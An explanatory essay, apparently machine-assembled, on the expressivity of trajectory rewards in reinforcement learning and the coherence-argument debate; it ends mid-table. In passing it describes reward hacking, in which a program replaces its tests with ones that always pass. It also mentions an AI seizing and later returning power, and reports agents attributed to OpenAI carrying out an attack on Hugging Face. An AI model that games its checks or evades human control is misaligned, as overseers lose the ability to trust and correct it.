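# Can Rewards over Whole Trajectories Express Any Values? What the Answer Means for Aligning Reinforcement Learning

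## Rewards, trajectories and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent receives numbers, called rewards, for its actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function, and a designer has to specify the desired behaviour mainly through it.

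Designers can have the rule score each step as the agent takes it, the state of the world at the end, or the complete record of what the agent saw and did. Writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) often say that a reward over complete records can express any values. Whether they are right depends on what "express" means.

### States, actions and returns

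The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it in detail. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's *state* and picks an *action*; one step later, it gets a reward and a new state. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, drive back to the charger. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and it needs rescuing.

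A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. In Sutton and Barto's chapter, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lets the policy depend on the whole history so far, so an agent may act differently in the same state depending on how it got there.

A *trajectory*, or history, is the record of what happens when an agent follows its policy to the end of an episode: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to the final state. It normally includes the agent's actions; a record that leaves them out is an *observation-only trajectory*. Because the environment and the policy can both behave randomly, one policy can lead to many different trajectories. Together, the policy and the environment determine a lottery over trajectories, meaning a probability for each possible trajectory.

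The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, but with γ = 0.9 its return is 10. The formula also simplifies computation, because the return from any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. An algorithm can therefore work out how good a state is from how good its successors are.

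All this assumes that the state has the Markov property, meaning that it includes every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future. Sutton and Barto present this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. Whoever sets up the model must include in the state anything from the past that matters.

### The reward hypothesis

The conjecture behind the model is known as the reward hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues credit it to a 2004 statement by Sutton. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives.

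That statement is stronger than it looks. A single number means that all benefits and harms are measured on the same scale. A cumulative sum means that the worth of an episode is the total worth of its steps, and an expected value means that only the average matters when outcomes depend on chance. Sutton and Barto don't try to prove the hypothesis but support it with examples: a walking robot rewarded in proportion to its forward motion, a maze with a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, and a chess program that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They also advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants, not how to achieve it, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game.

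Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis as one of their dogmas, while granting that it began as a way to organise thinking about goals and hardly deserves to be called a dogma. They worry that people who write down a reward function accept conditions on their goals without noticing. Bowling and colleagues had already worked out these conditions, reading "goals and purposes" as preferences between lotteries over histories. On that reading, a reward that depends only on the latest step exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over when an extra step comes first. With the four classic axioms alone, a reward function still exists, but it depends on the entire history.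 So a trajectory reward keeps the hypothesis's averaging but drops its requirement that reward be assigned step by step.

### What a reward function takes as input

A *final-state reward* depends only on s_T, the state in which the episode ends. The chess reward is close to this because it depends on the final board position, regardless of how the players got there.

A *per-step reward*, also called a Markov reward, is a function r(s, a, s′) of the latest state, action and next state. The return adds up these rewards. The penalty for each step in the maze and the reward for forward motion are both per-step rewards.

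A *trajectory reward* assigns a single number, R(τ), to a whole trajectory τ. The designer ranks policies by the expected value of R over the trajectories they produce. Such a reward can encode conditions that link distant moments, such as whether a promise made in the morning is kept by the evening. Designers lose no expressive power by moving to trajectory rewards, because the other kinds of reward are special cases of them. A final-state reward is a trajectory reward that ignores everything except the last state, and a discounted sum of per-step rewards is itself a function of the trajectory.

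Trajectory rewards can be hard to learn and compute. A task with ten possible state–action pairs at each of twenty steps has up to 10²⁰ trajectories, and a trajectory reward may give each an unrelated score. Partly for this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubted that arbitrary history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning and limited their study to per-step rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing a history-based reward can require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer may not have.

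### A courier that should ask first

A small example shows how the kinds of reward differ. A courier robot delivering a parcel makes two decisions. In step one it decides whether to ask the owner of a garden for permission to cross. In step two it takes either the garden or the road. The owner always says yes, the parcel always arrives, and the robot always ends up at the same door with the garden unharmed. Whether or not the robot asks, it begins step two in the same state, at the same fork with the same parcel.

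The designer wants the robot to ask permission when it intends to cross the garden, and only then. Crossing without asking is rude, and asking without crossing wastes the owner's time.

| Step one | Step two | Final state | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | garden | parcel delivered | 1 |
| ask | road | parcel delivered | 0 |
| no ask | garden | parcel delivered | 0 |
| no ask | road | parcel delivered | 1 |

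All four deliveries end in the same state, so a final-state reward must score them all the same. A per-step reward over these states cannot reproduce the designer's scores either. A trajectory reward can, because the table is itself a trajectory reward. But the trajectories must include actions, because observations alone do not show whether the robot asked.

The state in this example is enough to predict what will happen to the parcel. Whether the robot asked affects only how the designer judges the delivery, not where the robot can go next or where it will end up. The past can therefore affect the score without affecting the physics, and someone who includes in the state only what is needed to predict what happens next will leave it out.

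The example is also consistent with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the *what* and not the *how*. Asking permission is part of what the designer wants, even though it concerns how the parcel is delivered. It isn't a means of getting the parcel delivered, since the parcel arrives either way.

The scores also apply to policies that involve chance. Suppose the robot asks on a random half of its trips and then, without remembering whether it asked, crosses the garden at random half the time. It acts correctly half the time, so its expected score is ½. A robot that remembers whether it asked can vary its route just as much and still score 1 on every trip.

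*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, describes a task similar to the courier's. A robot on a grid should travel all the way around an obstacle in the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, just as whether the garden is right for the courier depends on what came before.

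### Three meanings of "express"

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to expressions in a language. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, so we can ask which preferences can be expressed in that language. In the earlier 2021 paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and the question is whether some reward function can convey it to him. The answer depends on whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. Whether the popular claim about trajectory rewards is true depends on much the same distinction.

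The claim may mean that for any policy, there is a reward function that makes it optimal, so that no other policy scores higher. This is true of trajectory rewards if the trajectories include the agent's actions. Alignment researchers usually state the claim in this form. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the researcher Rohin Shah with observing that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, which is a numerical score of how good an outcome is. Shah used the point to show how little follows from the fact that an agent maximises something.

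Making a behaviour optimal does not settle how the behaviours below it rank. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is just to reach the goal as fast as possible, it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still at the start, although any designer would care about the difference. An agent in training is below the optimum most of the time, so the ranking of its failures matters in practice. The courier's designer may well think that crossing without asking is worse than asking needlessly, but a reward that only makes "ask, garden" optimal need not reflect that.

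"Express" can also mean ranking trajectories as the designer wants them ranked. This is trivial for a trajectory reward when there are finitely many trajectories, because the designer can sort them from worst to best and assign increasing numbers, as in the courier table. But Abel and colleagues found orderings that no per-step reward can produce.

The claim is false in its most demanding sense, which requires the rewards to rank policies as the designer wants. A policy leads to a lottery over trajectories, and its score is the average over that lottery, so the numbers the designer assigns to trajectories determine the ranking of all policies. She might, for example, prefer that the courier toss a fair coin between its two acceptable deliveries rather than make the same one every day, perhaps because she wants the garden's owner and the people along the road to share the disturbance equally.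 Both deliveries score 1, so the coin toss also averages 1. No other scores would rank the coin toss above both deliveries, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

### What depends on the answer

A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has to put what she wants into a reward function. If no reward function of the permitted kind can express it, alignment by this route fails, however good the learning algorithm is. One serious example is the aim that humans remain in control of an AI system. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward Function Design* that no ranking of future states captures this aim, because a system could take power away from people now and hand it back much later, and the world would still end up with humans in control. As in the courier example, a reward based only on the final state would miss what went wrong along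 the way.

If reward functions are expressive enough, the difficulty lies elsewhere, and Byrnes divides it into two problems. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards behaviour that the designer did not want, as when a program earns points for passing a set of tests and replaces them with tests that always pass. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function may be fine, but the agent plans by what it has learned to value, which in unfamiliar situations can differ from what the reward function rewards. The existence of a correct reward function over trajectories solves neither problem. Even if the table of four scores is correct, the program that scores the courier might count any sound the robot makes at the gate as a request, or the robot might learn in training to ask at this one garden and then walk straight across the next.

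## Why any behaviour is optimal for some trajectory reward

Every policy is optimal for some trajectory reward, as long as the trajectories include the agent's actions. The proof takes a few lines. Rohin Shah used this result in 2018 against the argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems are bound to pursue goals, and people were still debating its implications in 2026.

### The construction and its proof

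Take any policy π that picks one definite action π(h) after each history h, where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Shah's reward function compares the agent's next action a with the action that π would take:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

In an episode of T steps, the agent collects T of these payments. Their sum depends only on the trajectory, so it is a trajectory reward:

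R(τ) = U(h₁, a₁) + U(h₂, a₂) + … + U(h_T, a_T)

The reward at each step is at most 1, so no trajectory can score more than T. An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, whatever the environment does, so it scores T on every trajectory it can produce. Its expected score is therefore T, which no policy can beat. This holds however the environment works and whether or not π is a sensible policy.

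No other behaviour does as well. Another policy can have an expected score of T only if it scores T on every trajectory it could produce, so it must agree with π after every history it can reach. It therefore reaches the same histories as π with the same probabilities. It may still differ from π in what it would do after a mistake that it never makes. If we also require the policy to be best from every history onwards, only π qualifies, because U still rewards the right action after a mistake.

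If π randomises, it is not the only optimal policy. For example, if π tosses a coin between two actions, U can give a reward of 1 for either. That makes π optimal, but always taking the first action is also optimal, as with the coin-tossing courier.

We can apply the construction to a courier whose policy is to ask for permission at the start and to take the road at the fork, whether or not it asked. The designer gave a score of 0 to the delivery this policy produces, in which the courier asks and then takes the road.

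| Step one | Step two | Payments under U | Total | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | garden | 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ask | road | 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 |
| no ask | garden | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no ask | road | 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

A delivery that the designer rejects now ranks first, and the two that she approves of tie for second. U does not reflect what she wants, because it is just the policy rewritten as a reward. She could write such a function for the behaviour she does want only if she already knew what the courier should do in every situation, and then she would have little need for a reward to work that out. The function may also be as long as a full list of the policy's choices.

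This reward doesn't need a memory. The policy depends only on the current state, so a per-step reward with r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise, produces the same totals, with 1 for asking at the start and 1 for taking the road at the fork. The same proof works for any policy of this kind. A trajectory reward adds something only when the right action depends on the past. Suppose that the courier should ask and cross the garden on days when the owner is outside, and otherwise take the road without asking, and that the state at the fork doesn't show whether the owner is outside. A per-step reward gives each route the same reward at the fork every day, so at best it can make the two routes tie, and then a courier that crosses without asking scores just as well. U can reward the right route on each kind of day because it depends on the whole history.

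The construction needs a change if the agent's actions can end the episode early. Because each step that follows π earns a reward, a longer episode offers more total reward. An agent might then depart from π once, lose one step's reward, and make up for it by following π through a long detour. Giving no reward after the first departure from π removes this incentive.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains an earlier version of the argument. It starts from a set H of histories in which the agent behaves as its users intend. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. According to the paper, whenever H is not empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all produce behaviour from H with certainty. In a random environment, this also requires that some policy can stay inside H whatever happens.

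The paper offers this as an existence proof for reward modelling, a method in which people give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the model's scores. If a correct reward function exists, a model might learn it. But the paper adds that the model must have enough capacity to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and that the trained agent must end up close enough to H. The existence proof doesn't show that any of these conditions hold.

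### Why the actions must be on record

U compares actions, so it needs a record of them. Suppose there is no such record, and an agent chooses once between three actions. Action A turns on a red or a green light with equal chance, B always turns on the red light, and C always turns on the green one. We want a reward that makes A strictly better than B and C.

If the trajectory records only the colour, the reward consists of two numbers, x for red and y for green. B is worth x, C is worth y, and A is worth (x + y)/2. The average of two numbers can't be greater than both, so A can never be strictly best. A can tie for best only if x = y, and then all three actions are equally good.

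If the trajectory also includes the action, the four possible trajectories are (A, red), (A, green), (B, red) and (C, green). A reward of 1 for the first two and 0 for the others makes A worth 1 and B and C worth 0.

An observation-only reward can't single out a policy if a mixture of other policies would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. In many environments this isn't a limitation because the observations reveal the actions, as a video of a chess game shows every move. But the courier's final scene doesn't show whether the robot asked.

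The example of the lights also shows why no trajectory reward could favour the courier that tosses a coin to choose between its two acceptable deliveries. That toss happens inside the policy, so the trajectory doesn't include it. Action A is also a coin toss, but the agent performs it in the world, and it becomes part of the trajectory. If the designer gives the courier a real coin and counts tossing it as an action, she can reward the toss.

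Someone who finds Shah's construction too easy can therefore object to including actions in the record. An action is usually a means to something else, and a reward for actions as such can make any behaviour optimal. Much of the debate about the construction is over whether it is fair to count actions, or whole histories, as things an agent may value.

### From optimality to predictions about AI

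Shah's target was the coherence argument. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out its two premises. The first is that, according to certain theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.) The second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be representable as maximising expected utility, and people often go on to conclude that they will behave in a goal-directed and possibly dangerous way.

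The standard illustration is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. It has spent $150 and is back where it started. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gives examples of this kind, argues that strong optimisation should eliminate any such mistake that a human could easily spot.

Shah accepts that a very capable agent will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, but objects that everything else will too. A robot that twitches at random on the floor maximises the function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes. The circular traveller maximises a function that ranks round trips above staying at home. If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we cannot predict from that alone that an AI system will gather resources, resist interference or do anything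 else in particular.

He supports this with a thought experiment. In a deterministic world that an AI could predict perfectly, there would be no lotteries to choose between, so most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would not apply. The remaining requirement would roughly be that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous presumably thinks it would be dangerous in that world too, and it would be strange if this requirement alone made it so.

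Shah similarly argues that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake it assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. This small error results in a sore toe. Fearing catastrophe makes sense for functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what makes a human life go well, but these are a special class, and the theorems don't show that an AI's utility function belongs to it.

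None of this implies that AI systems will be harmless, and Shah doesn't claim it does. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful. He wants that argument to rest openly on facts about what people build and how they train it, rather than be presented as if it followed from mathematics.

An obvious response is to allow utility functions only over states of the world, not over histories. Richard Ngo considers both options in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He agrees with Shah that no sequence of choices can count as incoherent if utility can depend on histories. If it can depend only on states, the circular traveller does look incoherent, but so do many reasonable people. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world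 at a single moment can't show whether this has happened, since records get lost or forged. A musician may want to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about duties and virtues also care about histories more than states, and that nearly everyone does so to some extent.

States don't give a clean test of coherence either. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, she has never been in this state before, so her choices didn't contradict each other. We ignore such differences because they seem trivial to us. When someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call it inconsistent, although the second offer came with the memory of the first. No theorem rules out an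 agent that cares a great deal about that difference. Ngo argues that to get the expected verdicts, we would have to define states by the features that humans find important, excluding those that extend over time, and the theorems don't supply such a definition. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the essay's overall argument.

*There are no coherence theorems* raises a separate objection to the coherence argument's first premise. The known theorems assume that an agent can compare any two options and that its comparisons are transitive, but these properties are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish about advanced AI. This objection doesn't depend on Shah's construction and would stand even if everyone agreed to talk only about states.

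In a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez grants that every behaviour maximises something, and asks when it is useful to describe a system that way. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility would be much longer and predict no better. By contrast, we could in principle compute a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but it is easier to ask which move would help it win. Fernandez proposes to call a system goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it, measured either by the effort of the person predicting or by the length of the predicting program.

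This explains why the function built from the twitching robot seems like a cheat. We can write it down only after we have seen the twitches, so it predicts none of them. But Shah replies, reasonably, that a system can be best modelled as having goals without being dangerous. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something and is being stubborn, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Which model is best depends less on the observer if we measure program length instead of personal convenience. Fernandez also doesn't claim that every goal-directed system is dangerous. He counts a mouse as goal-directed, and on his account the danger grows with the power of the optimiser that the best model describes. We can use the criterion to sort systems sensibly once we have watched them or know how they work, but not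 to predict which kind an AI company will build.

### Restricting what counts as an outcome

Coherence does have mathematical content if we limit what the agent may value. John Wentworth and David Lorell show this with a small theorem about agents that care only about how an episode ends. In their setting, the current state and action determine the next state, and the policy can depend only on the current state and the time. Each final state has a fixed value, and there is no reward before the final time T. An optimal policy must choose a best available action in every state at every time, including states it would never visit.

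The value of a state before the end is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach:

V(s, t) = the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, ending in the kitchen must be worth at least as much as ending in the hall, because a robot in the kitchen could have gone to the hall. The reverse must also hold for a robot in the hall, so the two rooms have equal value, and by the same reasoning so does the third. Staying put is therefore optimal only if all final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

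The general proof extends this. Whenever an optimal policy moves to a state x but could have moved to y, the final state it reaches from x must be worth at least as much as the one it would reach from y. Each such choice gives one inequality. If several inequalities form a loop, all the final states on the loop must have the same value. If the loops tie all final states together, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, which expresses no preference. Otherwise, we can sort the final states into tied groups, put the groups in an order that respects the remaining inequalities, and number them from worst to best. The policy is optimal when each final state's value is its group's number.

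So some policies maximise no final-state reward except a trivial one. It is enough that the agent's choices in different places conflict; no trading partner has to cheat it out of its money. Wentworth and Lorell add that a similar result holds if the policy only comes within ε of the best available value. Conflicting choices then force the values to lie within ε of each other instead of being exactly equal.

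The argument depends entirely on the restriction to final states, as they point out. If we allow rewards at earlier steps, the robot that never moves is again uniquely optimal, because we can give it a reward of 1 for each step at which it stays put. They conclude that coherence limits an agent that aims at something far from its present action. If an agent with conflicting choices maximises anything, it must mostly maximise things close at hand, such as the next action itself.

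Applying the theorem also requires knowing what the policy would do in every state, because we can always explain a single run by giving the highest value to the final state the robot reached. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly which state it is in, which is the main reason Wentworth and Lorell call it a toy. Without that assumption, the proof no longer works, and the agent has new options, such as changing the world to store information for later.

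Restricting rewards to final states doesn't help with the courier, because all four deliveries end in the same state and so every policy is optimal under every final-state reward. The theorem has content because it excludes preferences about how things happen, and the designer's preference is of that kind. If she accepted the restriction because it made coherence meaningful, she could not express what she wants.

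A less drastic way to limit outcomes is to group trajectories together when no optimising process in our world is likely to favour one over another, and to let utility depend only on the group. For example, no person or selection process is likely to favour one random sequence of a robot's twitches over another, so these sequences belong to the same group and no utility function can single out the one the robot actually produced. Similarly, in the coloured lights example, dropping the action from the record merges (A, red) with (B, red) and (A, green) with (C, green), so no reward can make A strictly best.

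Ngo answered that the argument now rests on facts about which goals to expect, so it's unclear what coherence adds. I think this is mostly right.

If people care only about the colour, an agent that serves them never needs action A, whichever colour they prefer. This conclusion still depends on the point about averages, as well as on what people care about.

Shah and Wentworth nearly agreed on this. Wentworth gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. He argued that its energy is limited and what counts as a resource is obvious, so coherence theorems should yield predictions about its movements that an experiment could disprove. Shah agreed that the necessary assumptions are often easy to supply for a particular system. He objects to the abstract argument, which starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent and infers the rest.

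### Pressure from makers, rivals and training

Even if coherence rules nothing out, it might make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but points out that this shows only that no behaviour has zero probability. She also argues that coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs, and that inventing a utility function that makes the behaviour look coherent doesn't show that the agent has that utility function.

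One of her examples is an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one, since they can't attend the morning classes. An outsider could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if it is really trying to get its user a good membership and save money, and weighs these aims differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a competitor's program that doesn't waste money has an advantage.

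Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent's preferences much as they were, but with fewer conflicts between them. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Because it now wastes less, it pursues its original aims more forcefully. In this sense, pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directedness.

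Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't made humans coherent. It may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't conflict, though an owner who sees no difference between Tuesdays and other days may want to correct it. AI Impacts likewise claims only a non-zero pressure, and only on systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness. Grace's argument is therefore compatible with Shah's. It gives a reason to expect agents with ordinary aims to pursue them more consistently, but it doesn't show that agents will have ordinary aims in the first place.

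In recent comments on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning environments usually score agents on later outcomes, so an agent that runs in circles scores worse. Training would therefore remove a preference for circular histories, even if that preference were coherent in theory. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and Yudkowsky says that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

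A reply in the same discussion splits the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah's point is that the first part needs its own argument. One possible argument is that developers train agents on verifiable outcomes, where a program checks the result (for example, whether code passes its tests). But this argument depends on what developers do and what their training produces, and developers could do something else. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack is evidence that current training can produce agents that are effective over many steps, and that evidence doesn't rely on a theorem about utility functions.

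The discussion also includes a good test case for competition. Suppose a stock-market game is played by high-school students who all want the prices to show funny numbers and don't care about finishing with a lot of play money. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes, although the students are all getting what they want. The reply is that these students soon run out of money, and anyone who trades consistently comes to dominate the market. Both points are correct. Competition for a resource favours agents that manage it well, but only if some of the players want it and losing it removes the others from the game.

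Shah is still right that the extra premise is needed, but training on outcomes makes it much easier to defend than it was in 2018. Such training works against preferences about how things happen when they lower the agent's score, but it doesn't necessarily remove the others. If developers grade the courier robot on delivery time and asking permission takes a minute, training will tend to produce a robot that doesn't ask. If they grade only whether the parcel arrives, asking doesn't affect the score, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If they score the whole trajectory by the designer's table, the robot loses points whenever it crosses without asking, so training favours asking.

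## Preferences that no trajectory reward can express

Shah's construction puts one chosen policy at the top, but it gives the designer no say in how the others rank. If she wants to rank all of them herself, she has to work with averages. A trajectory reward gives policy π the score

J(π) = P(τ₁)R(τ₁) + P(τ₂)R(τ₂) + …

where P(τ) is the probability that π produces trajectory τ. She can pick any numbers R(τ) she likes, but she can't change how the formula combines them. If one lottery over trajectories is an even mixture of two others, its score lies exactly halfway between theirs. Some rankings are incompatible with this rule, and no trajectory reward can produce them.

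### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which rankings are compatible with maximizing expected reward. Their theorem covers lotteries over outcomes of any kind, and here the outcomes are whole trajectories. It places four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences.

*Completeness* requires the designer to compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Someone who sees no way to compare justice with mercy violates this axiom, unlike someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality demands completeness, but most decision theorists still want it to be possible to fill the gaps in someone's preferences without breaking the other conditions. A trajectory reward fills every gap because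 it gives each lottery a number, so it can't express a refusal to compare, whether the designer's values are incommensurable or she wants gaps in an agent's preferences so that it won't resist shutdown.

*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

*Independence* requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads.

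*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that a ranking of lotteries over finitely many trajectories satisfies these axioms exactly when some trajectory reward produces it. Any ranking by average reward satisfies the axioms, which is easy to check. For the converse, we can build the reward from the preferences. Suppose the courier's designer thinks that crossing without asking is the worst kind of delivery and that asking needlessly is a smaller fault. We give a correct delivery a reward of 1 and crossing without asking a reward of 0. By continuity, she finds some mixture of the two exactly as good as asking needlessly, say a 70% chance of a correct delivery and a 30% chance of crossing without asking. Asking needlessly then gets a reward of 0.7.

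By independence, she can replace needless asking with that mixture inside any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. A courier that delivers correctly half the time and asks needlessly half the time is therefore as good as one that delivers correctly 85% of the time and crosses rudely 15% of the time. Its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. We can turn every lottery into a mixture of the best and worst deliveries this way, and she prefers the lottery with the larger share of the best delivery.

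The 0.7 contains more information than her ordering of the deliveries, which only places needless asking somewhere between 0 and 1. The exact score depends on which risks she would accept. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, since doubling every score or adding 5 to each leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Real environments don't offer every possible lottery. A trajectory reward can express a ranking of the available policies if the designer could extend that ranking to all lotteries without breaking an axiom.

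### Minimum probabilities, limits and priorities

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple ranking that breaks the axioms. An agent chooses once between actions A and B. The designer wants it to choose A with probability at least ½ and doesn't care how far above ½ the probability is. Always choosing A and choosing by a fair coin toss are then equally good, and both are better than always choosing B.

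"Always A" beats "always B" only if R(A) is greater than R(B). "Always A" ties with the coin toss only if R(A) = ½R(A) + ½R(B), so R(A) must equal R(B). No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Training pushes the agent towards choosing A every time if the designer gives A the higher reward, but the agent has no reason to favour A if the rewards are equal. The designer's preference violates independence, which requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers A to an even mixture of the two.

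Sometimes a designer who talks about probabilities means counts. Suppose she wants the courier to take the road on at least 15 of its 30 trips each month. If the trajectory covers the whole month, it contains the count, and a reward of 1 for 15 or more road trips expresses what she wants. A courier that tosses a fair coin before every trip to choose its route would satisfy a probability threshold of ½, but it would miss the monthly target about 43% of the time.

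Limits on averages lead to the same difficulty. Bowling and colleagues discuss constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose a delivery robot has three options and a limit on its average noise:

| Option | Deliveries per hour | Noise below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| quiet lane | 2 | 0 |
| high street | 4 | −1 |
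| stay parked | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants as many deliveries as possible within the noise limit. She prefers the lane to the high street, which is too noisy, and to staying parked, which delivers nothing. But a coin toss between the high street and staying parked also averages two deliveries an hour and exactly meets the limit, so she finds it as good as the lane. A trajectory reward would have to give the lane the average of the other two scores, which can't be higher than both.

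Independence fails here because mixing reverses a preference. She prefers the lane to the high street. But if we mix each evenly with staying parked, she prefers the high-street mixture, because it makes two deliveries an hour while the lane mixture makes one, and both are within the limit.

Critics often object that such preferences make people abandon their own plans. Suppose the designer chooses the coin toss and it comes up "high street". If she applies her rule again after the toss, she finds the high street too noisy and switches to the lane. But she could instead judge the plan as a whole and stick to it after the toss. The forum post *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* argues more generally that independence is stronger than rational choice requires and that rejecting it does not by itself make someone inconsistent.

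Strict priorities violate continuity instead. Suppose the designer wants the courier to minimise the probability of injuring anyone and to use speed only to break ties. Let A be fast and safe, B slow and equally safe, and C more dangerous. The designer prefers A to B, but mixing even a tiny chance of C into A makes it more dangerous than B, so the designer then prefers B. No mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, but a trajectory reward always implies an exchange rate between injuries and speed.

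Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from policies to numbers can reproduce a strict priority when both quantities vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own interval of numbers for the different speeds, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of risk than fractions. If the designer compares only finitely many policies, however, a large enough penalty for injuries gives the ranking she wants.

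### Comparing seventeen ways to specify an objective

These examples come from a larger comparison by Subramani and colleagues of 17 formalisms, or ways of specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether each formalism can express each of the others. They considered only stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone.

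They compare rankings and not just optimal policies, since an agent in training is usually below the optimum. Here is how the other 16 formalisms compare with trajectory rewards:

| Compared with trajectory rewards | Formalisms |
|---|---|
| Less expressive | per-step rewards; long-run average reward; reward machines; linear temporal logic |
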